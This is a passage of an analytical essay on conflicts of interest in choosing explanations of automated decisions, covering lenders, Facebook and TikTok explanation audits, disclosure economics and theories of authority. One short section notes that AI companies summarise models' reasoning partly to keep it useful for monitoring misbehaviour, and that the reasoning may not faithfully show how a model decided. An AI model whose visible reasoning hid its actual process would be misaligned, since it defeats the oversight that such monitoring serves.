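3. Advertisers bid for the space beside the explanation, based on the words in it, and the highest bidder wins. The auction takes no more than a tenth of a second.
4. The applicant sees the decision, the explanation and the advertisement together, and the organisation gets a share of what the advertiser pays.

The conflict of interest arises at the second step, because some explanations would attract higher bids than others. In Greene and colleagues' example, a company rejects a job applicant called Sally. She would have got an interview if she had learned Python or taken an MBA at a top business school. Learning Python is probably more practical for Sally, but if business schools pay more for advertising than programming courses do, the company earns more by telling her about the MBA.

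Greene and colleagues ran a simulation with the German Credit data to see how much a lender could earn from advertising. They trained a model, used DiCE to explain its decisions on 330 applicants, and scaled the results up to the 75.5 million credit card applications that they estimate Americans make each year. They assumed that 2.56% of rejected applicants would click on the advertisement and that an advertiser would pay $3.44 per click, both averages for financial advertising on Google's search engine. They assumed that four features (property, housing, telephone and employment) were worth ten times as much. Accepted applicants would also see explanations and advertisements, but they would click less often and advertisers would pay less.

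The table gives their revenue estimates. The last column divides each estimate by the 75.5 million applications.

| Lender's strategy | Yearly revenue | Revenue per application |
|---|---|---|
| Use DiCE's standard settings | $4.5 million | 6 cents |
| Prefer explanations that contain a valuable feature | $9.4 million | 13 cents |
| Add an unnecessary valuable feature to explanations | $11.2 million | 15 cents |
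| Reject more applicants | $14.7 million | 20 cents |
| Reject more applicants and add an unnecessary feature | $45.1 million | 60 cents |

The most aggressive strategy earns about ten times as much as the standard settings, but that is still only 60 cents per application, a tiny sum for a lender. The large percentage increases also depend on the assumption that some features are worth ten times as much as others. The simulation leaves out what the lender would lose by rejecting people who would have repaid, which would be far more than 60 cents on almost any loan worth making. Greene and colleagues suggest that rejecting extra applicants might be profitable when interest rates are very low, but that seems unlikely at these prices.

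The prices could be wrong. Some financial search terms cost up to $320 per click. If the same share of people clicked, an explanation that attracted that price would earn about $8 per rejection, which still wouldn't justify turning away many good borrowers.

Preferring the more valuable explanation, by contrast, costs the lender nothing, so a few extra cents per letter could be enough to determine which accurate explanation applicants receive, especially if software chooses automatically. The incentive to reject people is also stronger for organisations that lose little by doing so. Greene and colleagues mention universities, whose rankings can improve when they reject more applicants, and fraudsters, who could post fake jobs and sell advertising beside the rejections.

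They also see benefits. Most job applicants get little or no feedback, and companies might explain far more decisions if explanations paid for themselves. An applicant who currently hears nothing could be better off with a biased but accurate explanation. That argument is much weaker for lenders in countries that already require reasons, because the advertising would mostly change which reasons people get.

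Greene and colleagues described all this as a proposal. They were estimating the size of a market that did not yet exist, since by their account companies rarely offered consumers these kinds of explanation.

### What Facebook told its users

Researchers have studied real explanations mostly on social media, where a user can ask why a platform showed them an advertisement or a video. These decisions matter much less than loan decisions, but researchers can test the explanations by buying advertisements and creating accounts.

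Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations in 2014. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the accuracy of these explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 co-workers and relatives, who installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then bought 135 ad campaigns aimed at these people. Because they knew which characteristics they had asked Facebook to target, they could check what the explanations left out. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one participant, which gave the researchers 254 explanations to check.

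When the researchers targeted people by two or three characteristics at once, Facebook disclosed only one of them, which it seemed to choose by a fixed rule. In 23 campaigns that combined two characteristics of the same type, such as two interests, all 52 resulting explanations named the more common one. For example, when the researchers targeted people interested in both video games and photography, Facebook mentioned only video games, which interested 915 million users compared with 659 million for photography.

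The more common characteristic is usually less informative. If an advertiser targets mobile phone users who have a particular illness, the illness is what distinguishes them from everyone else. Andreou and colleagues warned that an advertiser could hide a sensitive characteristic by adding a very common one to its request, which Facebook would name instead. When the characteristics were of different types, Facebook gave priority to demographic ones and put behaviour last, though earlier research had found that people often consider behaviour more sensitive.

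Facebook replied through the news site Quartz that users had "consistently told us they prefer a few reasons". It also said it reviewed advertisements before publishing them to catch malicious advertisers. The first reply is a fair defence of short explanations, but it doesn't explain why Facebook would choose the most common characteristic over the most distinctive one, since a short explanation could still mention photography. A company that sells targeted advertising has an obvious interest in making the targeting look less intrusive, although the researchers had no evidence of why Facebook had adopted the rule.

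Andreou and colleagues found one error that looks much more like carelessness. They set no location in 65 campaigns, but every explanation suggested that the advertiser might have wanted to reach people who lived where the user was. They did not believe Facebook was misleading people on purpose, and it is hard to see what the company would have gained from the error. Facebook told Quartz it was working on a fix.

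Facebook later stopped letting advertisers target people with information from data brokers, which it had never properly explained to users. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, added a section to its ad explanations describing how the user's own activity had influenced the advertisement. Meta also began encouraging advertisers to let its AI choose the audience instead of specifying it themselves.

In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested the explanations after this change. They collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users and looked at the ones for local businesses, events and services. For 67% of these, Facebook gave only generic reasons, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. These reasons may accurately describe what the advertiser asked for, but they tell users almost nothing about why they saw an advertisement for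 a clinic in their own town.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta switched to AI targeting without developing explanations to match. If an advertiser specifies almost nothing, an explanation that lists the advertiser's choices will be nearly empty. They could not confirm their suspicion because Meta doesn't disclose which advertisements use the AI tools.

They also tested whether users could act on the explanations by asking Facebook to show them less of a topic. Among people who did this for parenting, the share of advertisements related to parenting fell from 16.3% to 13.9%, while among those who did nothing it rose from 13.0% to 19.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the result for weight control, the other topic. Only 46 people used the control for parenting and 28 for weight control, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

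If Castleman and Korolova are right about the cause, nobody at Meta had to choose a misleading explanation. The company improved the targeting, which earns money, but didn't keep the explanations up to date. That is careless, but it is also related to the conflict of interest, because a company that profits from a system and gains little from explaining it will probably spend more on the system than on the explanations.

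### What TikTok told its users

TikTok offers similar explanations for the videos it recommends. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested them with automated accounts, so they knew what each account had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. Some generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, appeared every time.

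The statement about comments was false, so TikTok was not choosing among accurate explanations. It may have been filling the panel with stock reasons. A clever deception seems less likely, because any user who has never commented can see that the statement is wrong. TikTok had also protected itself by saying only that its reasons "may include" the ones listed, as the trade site Social Media Today noted when the feature launched. The same wording would let a bank list almost any reason for a decision.

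Results like these can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of how TikTok personalises its recommendations and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. The work took about nine person-months. It also found that TikTok may ignore likes and follows from automated accounts in some tests. This could distort a study of what drives recommendations, but it wouldn't excuse telling an account that it had posted comments when it hadn't.

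Users can't easily check the platforms' explanations against the platforms' own records. European law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) examined what TikTok, Instagram and YouTube provide in response. None of the three included the criteria advertisers had used to target the person.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

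AI companies make a related choice when they decide how much of a chatbot's reasoning to show users. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and gave users a summary written by a model. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. In 2025 Google began giving users summaries too, and Anthropic began summarising the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models.

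Hiding the full text of a model's reasoning protects OpenAI's investment, because rivals could use the text to train their own models. OpenAI was unusually open about this commercial motive. Its monitoring argument is more public-spirited. OpenAI wanted the reasoning to remain useful for spotting problems, so it wanted to avoid training the model on what to say there. Reasoning produced without that training may not be fit to show to users.

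These reasons support keeping the full text private, but they don't determine what the summary should include. A company could leave out an embarrassing passage, and users who see only the summary would have no way to tell. This doesn't show that companies write misleading summaries, but it does mean these users have to trust the company's selection. Even the full text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

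### Lenders and employers

There seems to be no comparable audit of lenders or employers, and so no good estimate of how often they choose explanations for their own benefit. Goethals and colleagues wrote about what providers could do and why they might want to. Greene and colleagues simulated a hypothetical business. Brughmans and colleagues showed in experiments that a provider could keep almost any feature out of an explanation by switching algorithms, but they didn't measure how many companies do this.

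American regulators have suggested ways to work out the main reasons for refusing credit, but Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether lenders used them. A lender that has always used one method with its default settings, and never looked at an alternative, isn't choosing explanations strategically. Its applicants may still get poor explanations, for the same reasons that Facebook's users did.

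The social media audits worked because the researchers already knew the right answer. Andreou and colleagues had written the targeting instructions, and Mousavi and colleagues controlled the accounts. Someone who studies a bank's refusal letters from outside doesn't know which other explanations were available or why the bank didn't use them. Better evidence would have to come from inside the bank, for example from records of the explanations it generated and rejected, or from the employees who made the choice. A bank that keeps only the final letter may not be able to explain the choice either.

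## Arguments for leaving the choice to the provider

Nobody has shown that lenders commonly choose explanations for their own benefit, so defenders of the current practice can fairly ask why lenders should lose that choice. People accept explanations every day from doctors, mechanics and accountants who have a stake in the outcome. A conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but a lender's knowledge of its own model or its fear of losing customers, for example, might outweigh it.

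### Trust and trustworthiness

Surveys in which customers say they trust their bank, which the bank might cite, would be weak evidence that it is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so customers can trust a bank that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), complains that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. In a British poll from 2007, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. A patient can't tell from those figures whether a particular doctor is honest. Evidence about that is much harder to get, because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it.

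O'Neill recommends looking for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the matter at hand. Someone can sensibly trust a bank to look after their savings but not to choose what it tells them about a refusal. The bank may be just as competent at both, but its motives are different when the explanation could be used as evidence against it.

In *Internet Capital*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2004) argues that you trust someone when they want to continue their relationship with you and so have a reason to treat your interests as part of their own. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest".

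The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this describes only reliability. Its example is a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He may treat them well for years, but few people would call him trustworthy. Reliability could still be enough for a borrower who has been refused a loan. She doesn't need the bank to care about her, as long as it has a steady reason to choose an explanation that serves her.

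Hardin doubts that even a good relationship can support trust when a great deal is at stake. He asks who would sell a house for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments over twenty years. A mortgage lender faces similarly high stakes when an honest explanation could expose it to an expensive lawsuit.

### What the provider knows

The argument from expertise is that choosing a good explanation requires knowing the model, and the provider knows it best. A bank's analysts, for example, know which records are unreliable, which inputs nearly duplicate each other and what happens when they change a setting. A regulator without this knowledge could easily prescribe bad settings.

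This is a good reason to consult the bank. It would also be a good reason to let the bank decide if there were a correct explanation that only an expert could find. But if Bordt and colleagues are right about complicated models, there isn't one. Technical expertise can't determine whether the woman with the temporary job should be told about her gender or her contract.

The bank also knows only what is in its data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on records of age and blood pressure. An explanation might attribute a disease to the patient's age when smoking caused it, because the data omitted smoking. A lender's model might likewise take account of three missed payments but not the hospital stay that led to them. The borrower knows about the hospital stay, whether she wants to contest the decision or reapply, and whether she could realistically change her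 job.

The bank can supply the candidate explanations and advise whoever sets the rule for choosing among them, so its expertise does not mean it must also make the choice.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

A bank that gives people misleading explanations may lose their future business, and the business of anyone they warn. Bordt and colleagues accept that this risk can discourage incorrect explanations when the provider and the recipient deal with each other over a long period, because the provider would lose trust that it needs later. In a one-off exchange, the provider may have no incentive to tell the truth. They add that the recipient has to be able to test the explanations or have an expert test them.

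Some users of explanations have long relationships with providers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool sees the tool's explanations every day and can compare them with what happens to patients. A loan broker who sends hundreds of applicants to the same few lenders could notice if people who followed a lender's advice kept getting refused. A small firm that renews its overdraft every year also has some leverage.

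Individual borrowers have less power to make a bank explain its decisions well. Most people apply for a mortgage only a few times in their lives, and a bank has little business to lose from someone it has just refused. A refused applicant who already has a current account there has more influence, because the bank would like to keep the account. Job applicants and prospective students rarely deal with the same organisation often enough to punish it for a poor explanation. A defendant refused bail can't take the case to a competing court.

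Competition also requires that people can switch to another provider. Goethals and colleagues worry that a few large technology companies already hold much of the power over AI, and that control over explanations would give them more. Facebook's explanations were poor even though its users deal with the company daily.

A more basic weakness is that a bank's reputation suffers only from what people find out. Suppose the bank sends candidate C to the woman with the temporary job, telling her she would have got the loan with a permanent job and slightly more income. By the time she reapplies, she is a year older and has the permanent job and the higher income, as C described, and the model approves her. She has no reason to complain and may well recommend the bank to her friends, though it never told her that candidate A, which mentioned gender, had ranked first. Reputation gives banks a reason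 to send accurate explanations, but very little reason to choose one accurate explanation over another.

Hardin notes that people who can't rely on a continuing relationship often use third parties instead, such as a professional body that tests its members' competence. A third party could certify explanations too, but the customer would then be relying on the certifier as well as the bank.

### How silence can give a seller away

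In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more exact argument that market pressure can make companies reveal unflattering facts, even to customers who will never return. Economists call this process unravelling.

Imagine three sellers whose goods have qualities of 90, 50 and 10. Each seller can prove its quality at no cost and can't fake the proof. Buyers know the three qualities but not which seller has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

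| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 50 and 10 | 50 | The seller of quality 90 |
| 50 and 10 | 30 | The seller of quality 50 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

If no seller discloses its quality, buyers pay the average, which is 50. The best seller can get 90 by proving its quality, so it does. Buyers then work out that the remaining sellers average 30, which gives the middle seller a reason to disclose too. Only the worst seller is left, and it can't hide its quality by staying silent, because sceptical buyers now assume the worst of any seller that does.

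Lenders might also disclose voluntarily. Suppose three banks' models depend on gender heavily, slightly and not at all. The bank whose model doesn't depend on gender would publish proof of it. The bank whose model depends on it slightly would then disclose that, to avoid being mistaken for the worst. Applicants could infer that the remaining bank's model depends on gender heavily, so a regulator would not need to require disclosure.

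Real sellers often disclose less than the unraveling argument predicts. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review the research on disclosure, and one of their main questions is why this happens. The answers matter for borrowers because unraveling depends on several conditions that seldom hold for refused applicants.

### The applicant who sees one explanation

Buyers have to be able to verify what sellers disclose. A refused applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so she can test an explanation only by making the change it suggests and applying again. Penalties for false statements can partly replace verification by deterring lies. But proof that an explanation is true doesn't show how the bank chose it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. The chart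 may be correct, but the customer should still wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

Buyers also have to know what a seller could have disclosed. When a seller withholds a quality score, buyers can see that it is missing, but a rejected applicant who gets a letter with a true reason in it sees no sign that anything was left out. She doesn't know whether the bank generated one explanation or a hundred, or whether any of them mentioned gender. If banks have no accepted way to prove that gender was irrelevant, an applicant who suspects every bank that doesn't prove it will suspect the honest ones too.

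Scepticism works less well if some sellers have nothing to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 result that bad sellers can then hide among uninformed ones. Suppose three sellers have tested their goods and got 90, 50 and 10, while three others have goods of the same qualities but never tested them. The tested sellers with 90 and 50 disclose, and the tested seller with 10 stays silent. Buyers can't distinguish that seller from the three untested ones, so they pay all four the average, (90 + 50 + 10 + 10) ÷ 4 = 40. The tested seller with 10 therefore gets 40 by staying silent, instead of the 10 it would get by disclosing.

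Banks can hide how they chose an explanation in the same way. A lender that ran five methods and kept the most convenient result can send the same letter as a lender that has only ever run one method with its default settings and has no other explanation to disclose.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. Explanation software is often free, but an explanation that leads to a discrimination claim could cost a bank a great deal. If disclosure costs 25 in the original example, the seller of quality 50 stops disclosing because it would gain only 20, and the worst seller gets 30. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that even when disclosure is free, a firm with good or bad quality may withhold information that would make customers more sensitive to price and so reduce profits.

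Voluntary disclosure also depends on customers understanding what they read. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) find that companies may choose not to disclose information if too few customers would understand it, and that requiring disclosure by law then benefits at least some customers. They expect such requirements to be most useful when the information is difficult to understand, as feature attributions surely are.

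An earlier paper, Fishman and Hagerty's *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990), deals more directly with choosing among true statements. It studies a party that can disclose only some of what it knows, and shows that under certain circumstances people learn more if a rule limits which items that party may choose.

Suppose, for example, that a bank runs ten independent fairness tests on its model, each as likely to look good as bad, and publishes one result. If the bank chooses the test, it will have at least one good result 1,023 times out of 1,024, so customers learn almost nothing from seeing one. If a rule names the test in advance, the result will be good only half the time, so customers learn something from it. With only two tests, customers can learn more when the bank chooses, because a bank with no good result to publish must have failed both. A bank choosing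 among a hundred counterfactuals is much closer to the ten-test case.

The economists Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani show in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (2019) that companies and customers can both benefit when companies use personal information to decide what to tell each customer. A loan officer who picks the most achievable advice for each applicant does something similar. But the results depend on how much companies compete, whether customers are wary, and whether companies can set a personal price for each customer. Lenders often set personal prices, and many refused applicants don't know they have reason to be wary.

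*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) gives a reason for regulators to be careful about what they require companies to disclose. In its model, a seller discloses information partly to steer buyers towards more profitable goods. If a rule reveals which goods are more profitable, the seller loses its reason to steer and may disclose less. For example, a lender required to disclose that it earns more from a 19% loan than from an 8% loan might stop volunteering advice about either. This is a good argument against relying on disclosure of motives alone, but it is weaker where the law also requires the lender to give reasons, because the lender can't then stay silent.

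### A market with two lenders

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, study mandatory explanations with a mathematical model of two competing firms, using lending as their main example. A policy-maker decides how much the firms should explain, and the firms choose their quality and prices. A customer's benefit from buying from one of the firms is

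benefit = *V* + *θ* × quality − price − *t* × (1 − *ξ*) × distance

Here *V* is the basic value of the product and *θ* is how much the customer cares about quality, from 0 to 1. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Distance measures how badly the firm's explanation method suits the customer, and *t* is how much a bad fit matters. If *t* is 10 and the distance is 0.5, the customer loses 5 when the firm explains nothing, 2.5 when it explains half, and 0 when it explains everything.

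Quality costs a firm *β* × quality², but explanations cost it nothing. The policy-maker wants to maximise welfare, which is firms' profits plus customers' benefits. It can force both firms to explain at a chosen level, or let each firm decide whether to explain at that level or not at all.

Requiring firms to explain their automated decisions generally produces at least as much welfare as leaving explanations optional. The requirement adds nothing when *β* × *t* is small, because customers then choose between the two firms mainly on quality and both firms are willing to explain anyway. When customers care more about explanations, at most one firm explains voluntarily, so a requirement can make a difference.

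Requiring full explanations can backfire. If two competing firms use different explanation methods, some customers prefer one firm's explanations and some prefer the other's, which lets both firms charge more. Full explanations remove that difference. The firms then compete so hard on price that they can't recover what they spent on quality, and both may leave the market. If they use the same method, the market may have no stable outcome above a certain level of explanation.

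The claim in the paper's title is based largely on these failures. But in every stable outcome under a requirement, more explanation increases welfare. This supports requiring less than full explanation in some markets, which is very different from letting firms decide for themselves.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ask what the firms would do without regulation. When the firms use different methods and customers choose mainly on explanations, both set the level of explanation at 1 − 1 ÷ (36 × *β* × *t*). If *β* × *t* is 1, they explain about 97% of each decision and withhold the rest to protect their prices. In a simplified version with only two possible prices and two levels of quality, customers can get more explanation and greater benefits without regulation than with it.

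They think the simplified version may suit lending, where interest rates could be similar across the market. That is doubtful, since lenders charge different borrowers different rates. Today's lenders also seem unlike firms that volunteer 97% of the explanation.

*ξ* measures only how much a firm explains, which is the bigger problem for the question of who should choose. A bank that explains six of its model's eight inputs scores 0.75, whether it leaves out two trivial inputs or the two that stand in for race and gender. Firms in the paper's model never choose which inputs to explain in order to protect themselves. The paper's example of an explanation is for a rejected loan application, but nobody in its model is refused, because every customer buys from one of the firms. Explanations attract customers in this market, but a refused applicant gets hers after the bank has already decided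 not to take her as a customer.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies might argue for explaining less because explanations could help rivals copy a model, which would discourage companies from investing in better ones. Researchers have shown that it can be possible to copy a model from its inputs and outputs. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately leave out this reason and one other. They wrote in 2022 that they knew of no case in which explanations had led to copying or the loss of trade secrets in practice.

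A company may still have secrets worth protecting, and European courts have had to weigh them against people's right to an explanation. But secrecy is mostly a reason to limit how much a bank reveals. A letter with candidate C reveals about as much of the model as one with candidate A. If the bank can safely disclose only one sentence, a regulator could accept that limit and still set the rule for choosing the sentence.

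The risk of gaming is one argument for letting a bank choose which explanation to give. If applicants learn what improves their chances of approval, some may change their records without becoming safer to lend to. For example, someone could borrow money from a relative, put it in a savings account for a week, and apply again. The bank therefore has a good reason not to tell people that a larger savings balance would have been enough.

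The risk of gaming doesn't justify withholding every explanation a bank would like to avoid. Paying off card debt may get an applicant approved because it makes them a safer borrower, which the bank should welcome. Applicants can't game their age and would find it difficult to rewrite years of rental history, so a bank can't easily cite gaming as a reason to leave out a proxy for demographic group. The bank could list the inputs that are easy to fake before it generates any explanations, so that it can't add an embarrassing one later.

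### Rules for a young technology

Some critics of regulation argue that rules would lock in methods that are still improving. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Brian Krzanich, then the head of the chipmaker Intel, who thought it too early to regulate AI because the technology was in its "infancy". Rules that name a particular method do carry this risk. If a regulator had made LIME compulsory in 2016, it would have had to either revise the rule when SHAP appeared the following year or keep lenders from using SHAP.

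A rule could, however, let lenders choose the method but require them to do so before they see any results, and to record when they change it. Companies can also get stuck with a method when no rule requires it. LIME and SHAP, for example, will be hard to replace if everyone's software already includes them.

Mohammadi and colleagues also cite Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who doubts the value of explanations. Norvig argues that people aren't very good at explaining their own decisions either, and that watching a system's outputs over time is a better way to judge it. Bordt and colleagues similarly advise examiners to test a model directly. Norvig's argument makes explanations less important, but it doesn't favour letting the company choose them. His method also offers little to a refused borrower, who sees only one output.

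### Providers with good intentions

A company might also choose an explanation for the public's benefit, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. Suppose a bank's top-ranked explanation for many refusals is that the applicants live in a poor, mostly immigrant district. The bank worries that publicising this would encourage the belief that immigrants don't repay their debts, so it cites the applicants' incomes instead.

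The worry about harming public debate is reasonable, but omitting the district deprives the people the omission is supposed to protect of the fact they would most need to challenge the bank. The bank could instead leave the district out of its public statements and still mention it in private letters. Only harm to public debate justifies the omission, and a letter to one applicant causes very little.

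The applicants also can't tell whether the bank is being kind or trying to avoid a lawsuit. Even if the bank means well, Goethals and colleagues would question its right to make the choice.

### When provider choice is defensible

Provider choice is easiest to defend when the recipient could notice a bad choice and respond to it. A company that buys a fraud-detection system can run it on its own cases, ask the supplier for other explanations, and switch to a competitor if the answers are evasive. A government rule about which explanation the company should receive would probably add cost for little benefit. Provider choice is also harmless when little depends on the explanation, as when a shop tells a customer why it recommended a pair of shoes.

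A person refused a mortgage lacks the company's bargaining power, so the bank would have to offer something in its place. It could specify its explanations before seeing any applications, including which inputs it will leave out and why. It could show applicants the alternatives on request, in language most of them understand, and let someone independent run the model to check that nothing is missing. The bank would still choose the explanation and could still use what it knows about the model. O'Neill warns that such safeguards can fail if they produce only paperwork, as when patients sign medical consent forms they can't follow. Forty pages of model documentation would not help an applicant judge the bank any better than a single sentence would.

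## What would give anyone the authority to choose

Even if a bank adopted every one of those safeguards and chose explanations better than anyone else would, that would not show that it had the right to choose them. Similarly, a neighbour who knows far more than you do about bringing up children has no authority to set your children's bedtime.

### Power, legitimacy and authority

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Lazar asks what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. Someone uses power legitimately if they keep to the rules that limit it, and has authority if they have the right to use it at all. A retired judge who passed a fair sentence and followed the correct procedure could answer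 the first two questions but not the third, because a retired judge no longer has the right to sentence anyone.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority more narrowly, as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A bank that sends a refusal letter isn't commanding the applicant to do anything, so on that definition it hardly needs authority to send one. But she usually can't get any explanation other than the one in the letter, so Lazar's definition fits her situation better.

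The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) also distinguishes practical authorities, who give people reasons to act, from theoretical ones, who give people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. Accuracy would be enough to make the bank worth believing. But the bank also chooses which of many accurate statements the applicant hears, and accuracy doesn't give it the right to make that choice.

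### The argument against a well-meaning company

Goethals and colleagues doubted that an unregulated company may withhold explanations even for the good of society. With Lazar's definitions, that doubt becomes an argument:

1. Choosing which explanation people get shapes what they can contest.
2. Shaping what people can contest is power over them.
3. Nobody may use such power without authorisation.
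4. Companies have no such authorisation.

If these premises are true, a company has no right to choose, however kind its motives. None of the premises is about motives, so the company can't answer the argument by proving that it is honest.

The claim about contesting is true of most refused borrowers. If the bank sends the woman with the temporary job candidate C, which omits gender, she keeps every legal right to complain of discrimination, but without candidate A she may never think to do so. The bank has less influence over someone who can get a second explanation elsewhere, such as from an examiner who can run the model.

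This is power by Lazar's definition, since the bank shapes what she believes and tries next and she can't do the same to the bank. But the definition also covers newspaper editors and estate agents, and nobody thinks an estate agent needs a public mandate to mention a house's good features before its faults. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that this particular power needs authorisation.

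Lazar doesn't demand authorisation for all power. For example, people have power over someone whose love they don't return, but they need no authorisation for it because whom they love is their own business. The requirements are also loose when little is at stake, and strictest when the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions.

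A bank could reply that it governs nobody, because it is deciding only what to do with its own money and what to write in its own letters. That is a good reply about the loan itself. But the law forbids lenders to discriminate, and refused applicants help enforce that law when they complain. A bank that chooses which evidence they see helps decide whether the law is applied to it, and its freedom over its own money doesn't include that choice. This supports a narrower premise than the original, which is that the bank needs authorisation for choices that affect whether people can enforce their rights, but probably not for tips on how to reapply.

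The weakest claim is that companies have no authorisation. Banks operate under licence, and a legislature that requires reasons but doesn't specify the method has arguably given lenders the choice. But Lazar thinks authority must be traceable from the decision back to the public, through each body that authorised the next. A statute's silence does little to establish that authority, because legislators who have never heard of a reference population can't have decided that lenders may pick one.

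Lazar uses online copyright as an example of delegation going wrong. Governments leave enforcement to the big platforms, which are typically immune from liability if they promptly block pirated material. The platforms want to keep their costs and legal risks low, so they block too much, and in Lazar's view they are rewriting copyright law without permission. A bank that must give reasons for its decisions, but may choose how to find them, has similar freedom to serve its own interests.

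A legislature could close the gap by stating which choices lenders may make and within what limits. The argument therefore shows only that companies need permission to choose.

### Consent and going elsewhere

A bank might say that its customers gave it permission. The application form could state that the bank will decide which reasons to give, and anyone who objects could apply to another lender. Consent can create a right to decide. Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate on a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise.

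A sentence on page nine of a form is a much weaker basis for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for treating behaviour as unspoken consent. Everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, the consent must be clear and easy to give, and refusing must not do the person too much harm. Estlund adds that nobody can consent to something without realising it. An applicant would have to know that several accurate explanations exist before consenting to let the bank choose one, and most applicants have no reason to suspect that.

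Lazar, writing about digital platforms, raises two further problems with consent. It counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and nobody can give it on behalf of others who will be harmed. Ten competing lenders give an applicant little alternative if each chooses its own explanations, because she can change only which company chooses for her. And if a hundred women who were refused loans accept letters that leave out gender, the next woman loses whatever their complaints might have revealed, which none of them could give up on her behalf.

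The consent argument is even weaker when only one lender or employer is available. David Hume compared citizens who stay in their country to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard doesn't mean he has agreed to obey. A nurse in a town with one hospital, or a borrower whose records satisfy only one lender, is in a similar but less dire position.

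Hume's comparison doesn't prove that such agreements are void. People buy health insurance to avoid terrible costs, and the contract still binds them. A borrower with only one willing lender still has to repay the loan, but she understood that term and received money in exchange. It is much harder to see how her lack of options could entitle the lender to control the evidence about its own conduct.

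Consent works best between equals. For example, a company can reasonably agree to let its software supplier choose the explanation method if the company knows that methods differ and negotiates terms with the supplier.

### What Lazar thinks the powerful must explain

Most scholars say that explanations are for the person affected. Lazar thinks that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, because its members authorise the power to govern and may need to withdraw it.

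Lazar starts from three values: freedom from wrongful interference, relations in which people treat one another as equals, and a society's control over its shared life. One person's power over others threatens all three. Democratic control over who holds the power, together with rules that limit it, can remove the threat, but only if people can tell that both exist. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

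Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, in secret and without leaving a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The stranger really is a constable but can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The town failed to create authority because it acted in secret.

On Lazar's account, an explanation is adequate if a reasonably competent citizen can use it to tell whether someone is exercising power legitimately and with proper authority. The citizen doesn't have to understand every detail of the model, and the explanation doesn't have to be tailored to each person's abilities. Lazar describes several things an explanation should reveal, and the table applies them to a lender.

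| What citizens need to know | What a lender would have to show |
|---|---|
| Which rules it applied | The approval threshold and any policy that overrides the model |
| What evidence it used | The data behind the model and the applicant's score |
| Whether it treated like cases alike | What happens when only gender or race differs |
| Whether the decision was robust | Whether a tiny change in the data, or an equally good model, would reverse it |
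| Whether it decided for the right reasons | Which inputs mattered, and whether they cause default or merely go with it |
| Who was responsible | Which people made the design choices, and who authorised them |

The Australian scandal known as Robodebt shows why the rules matter. An automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay benefits. A class action revealed that it had averaged their incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. People could see the problem once they knew the rule, without having to understand a neural network.

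Lazar names no single best explanation method, and the table suggests this is because each question calls for a different one. To find out whether the bank treats men and women alike, a citizen would want to compare candidate A, a man with a temporary job and €28,000, with a woman whose record is otherwise the same. If the model approves him and refuses her, gender made the difference. A rule that picks the shortest or closest counterfactual would not produce that comparison, because it is designed to find an approval, not to test for equal treatment. Lazar warns that even this test can mislead, especially for race, because a model may infer race from other inputs.

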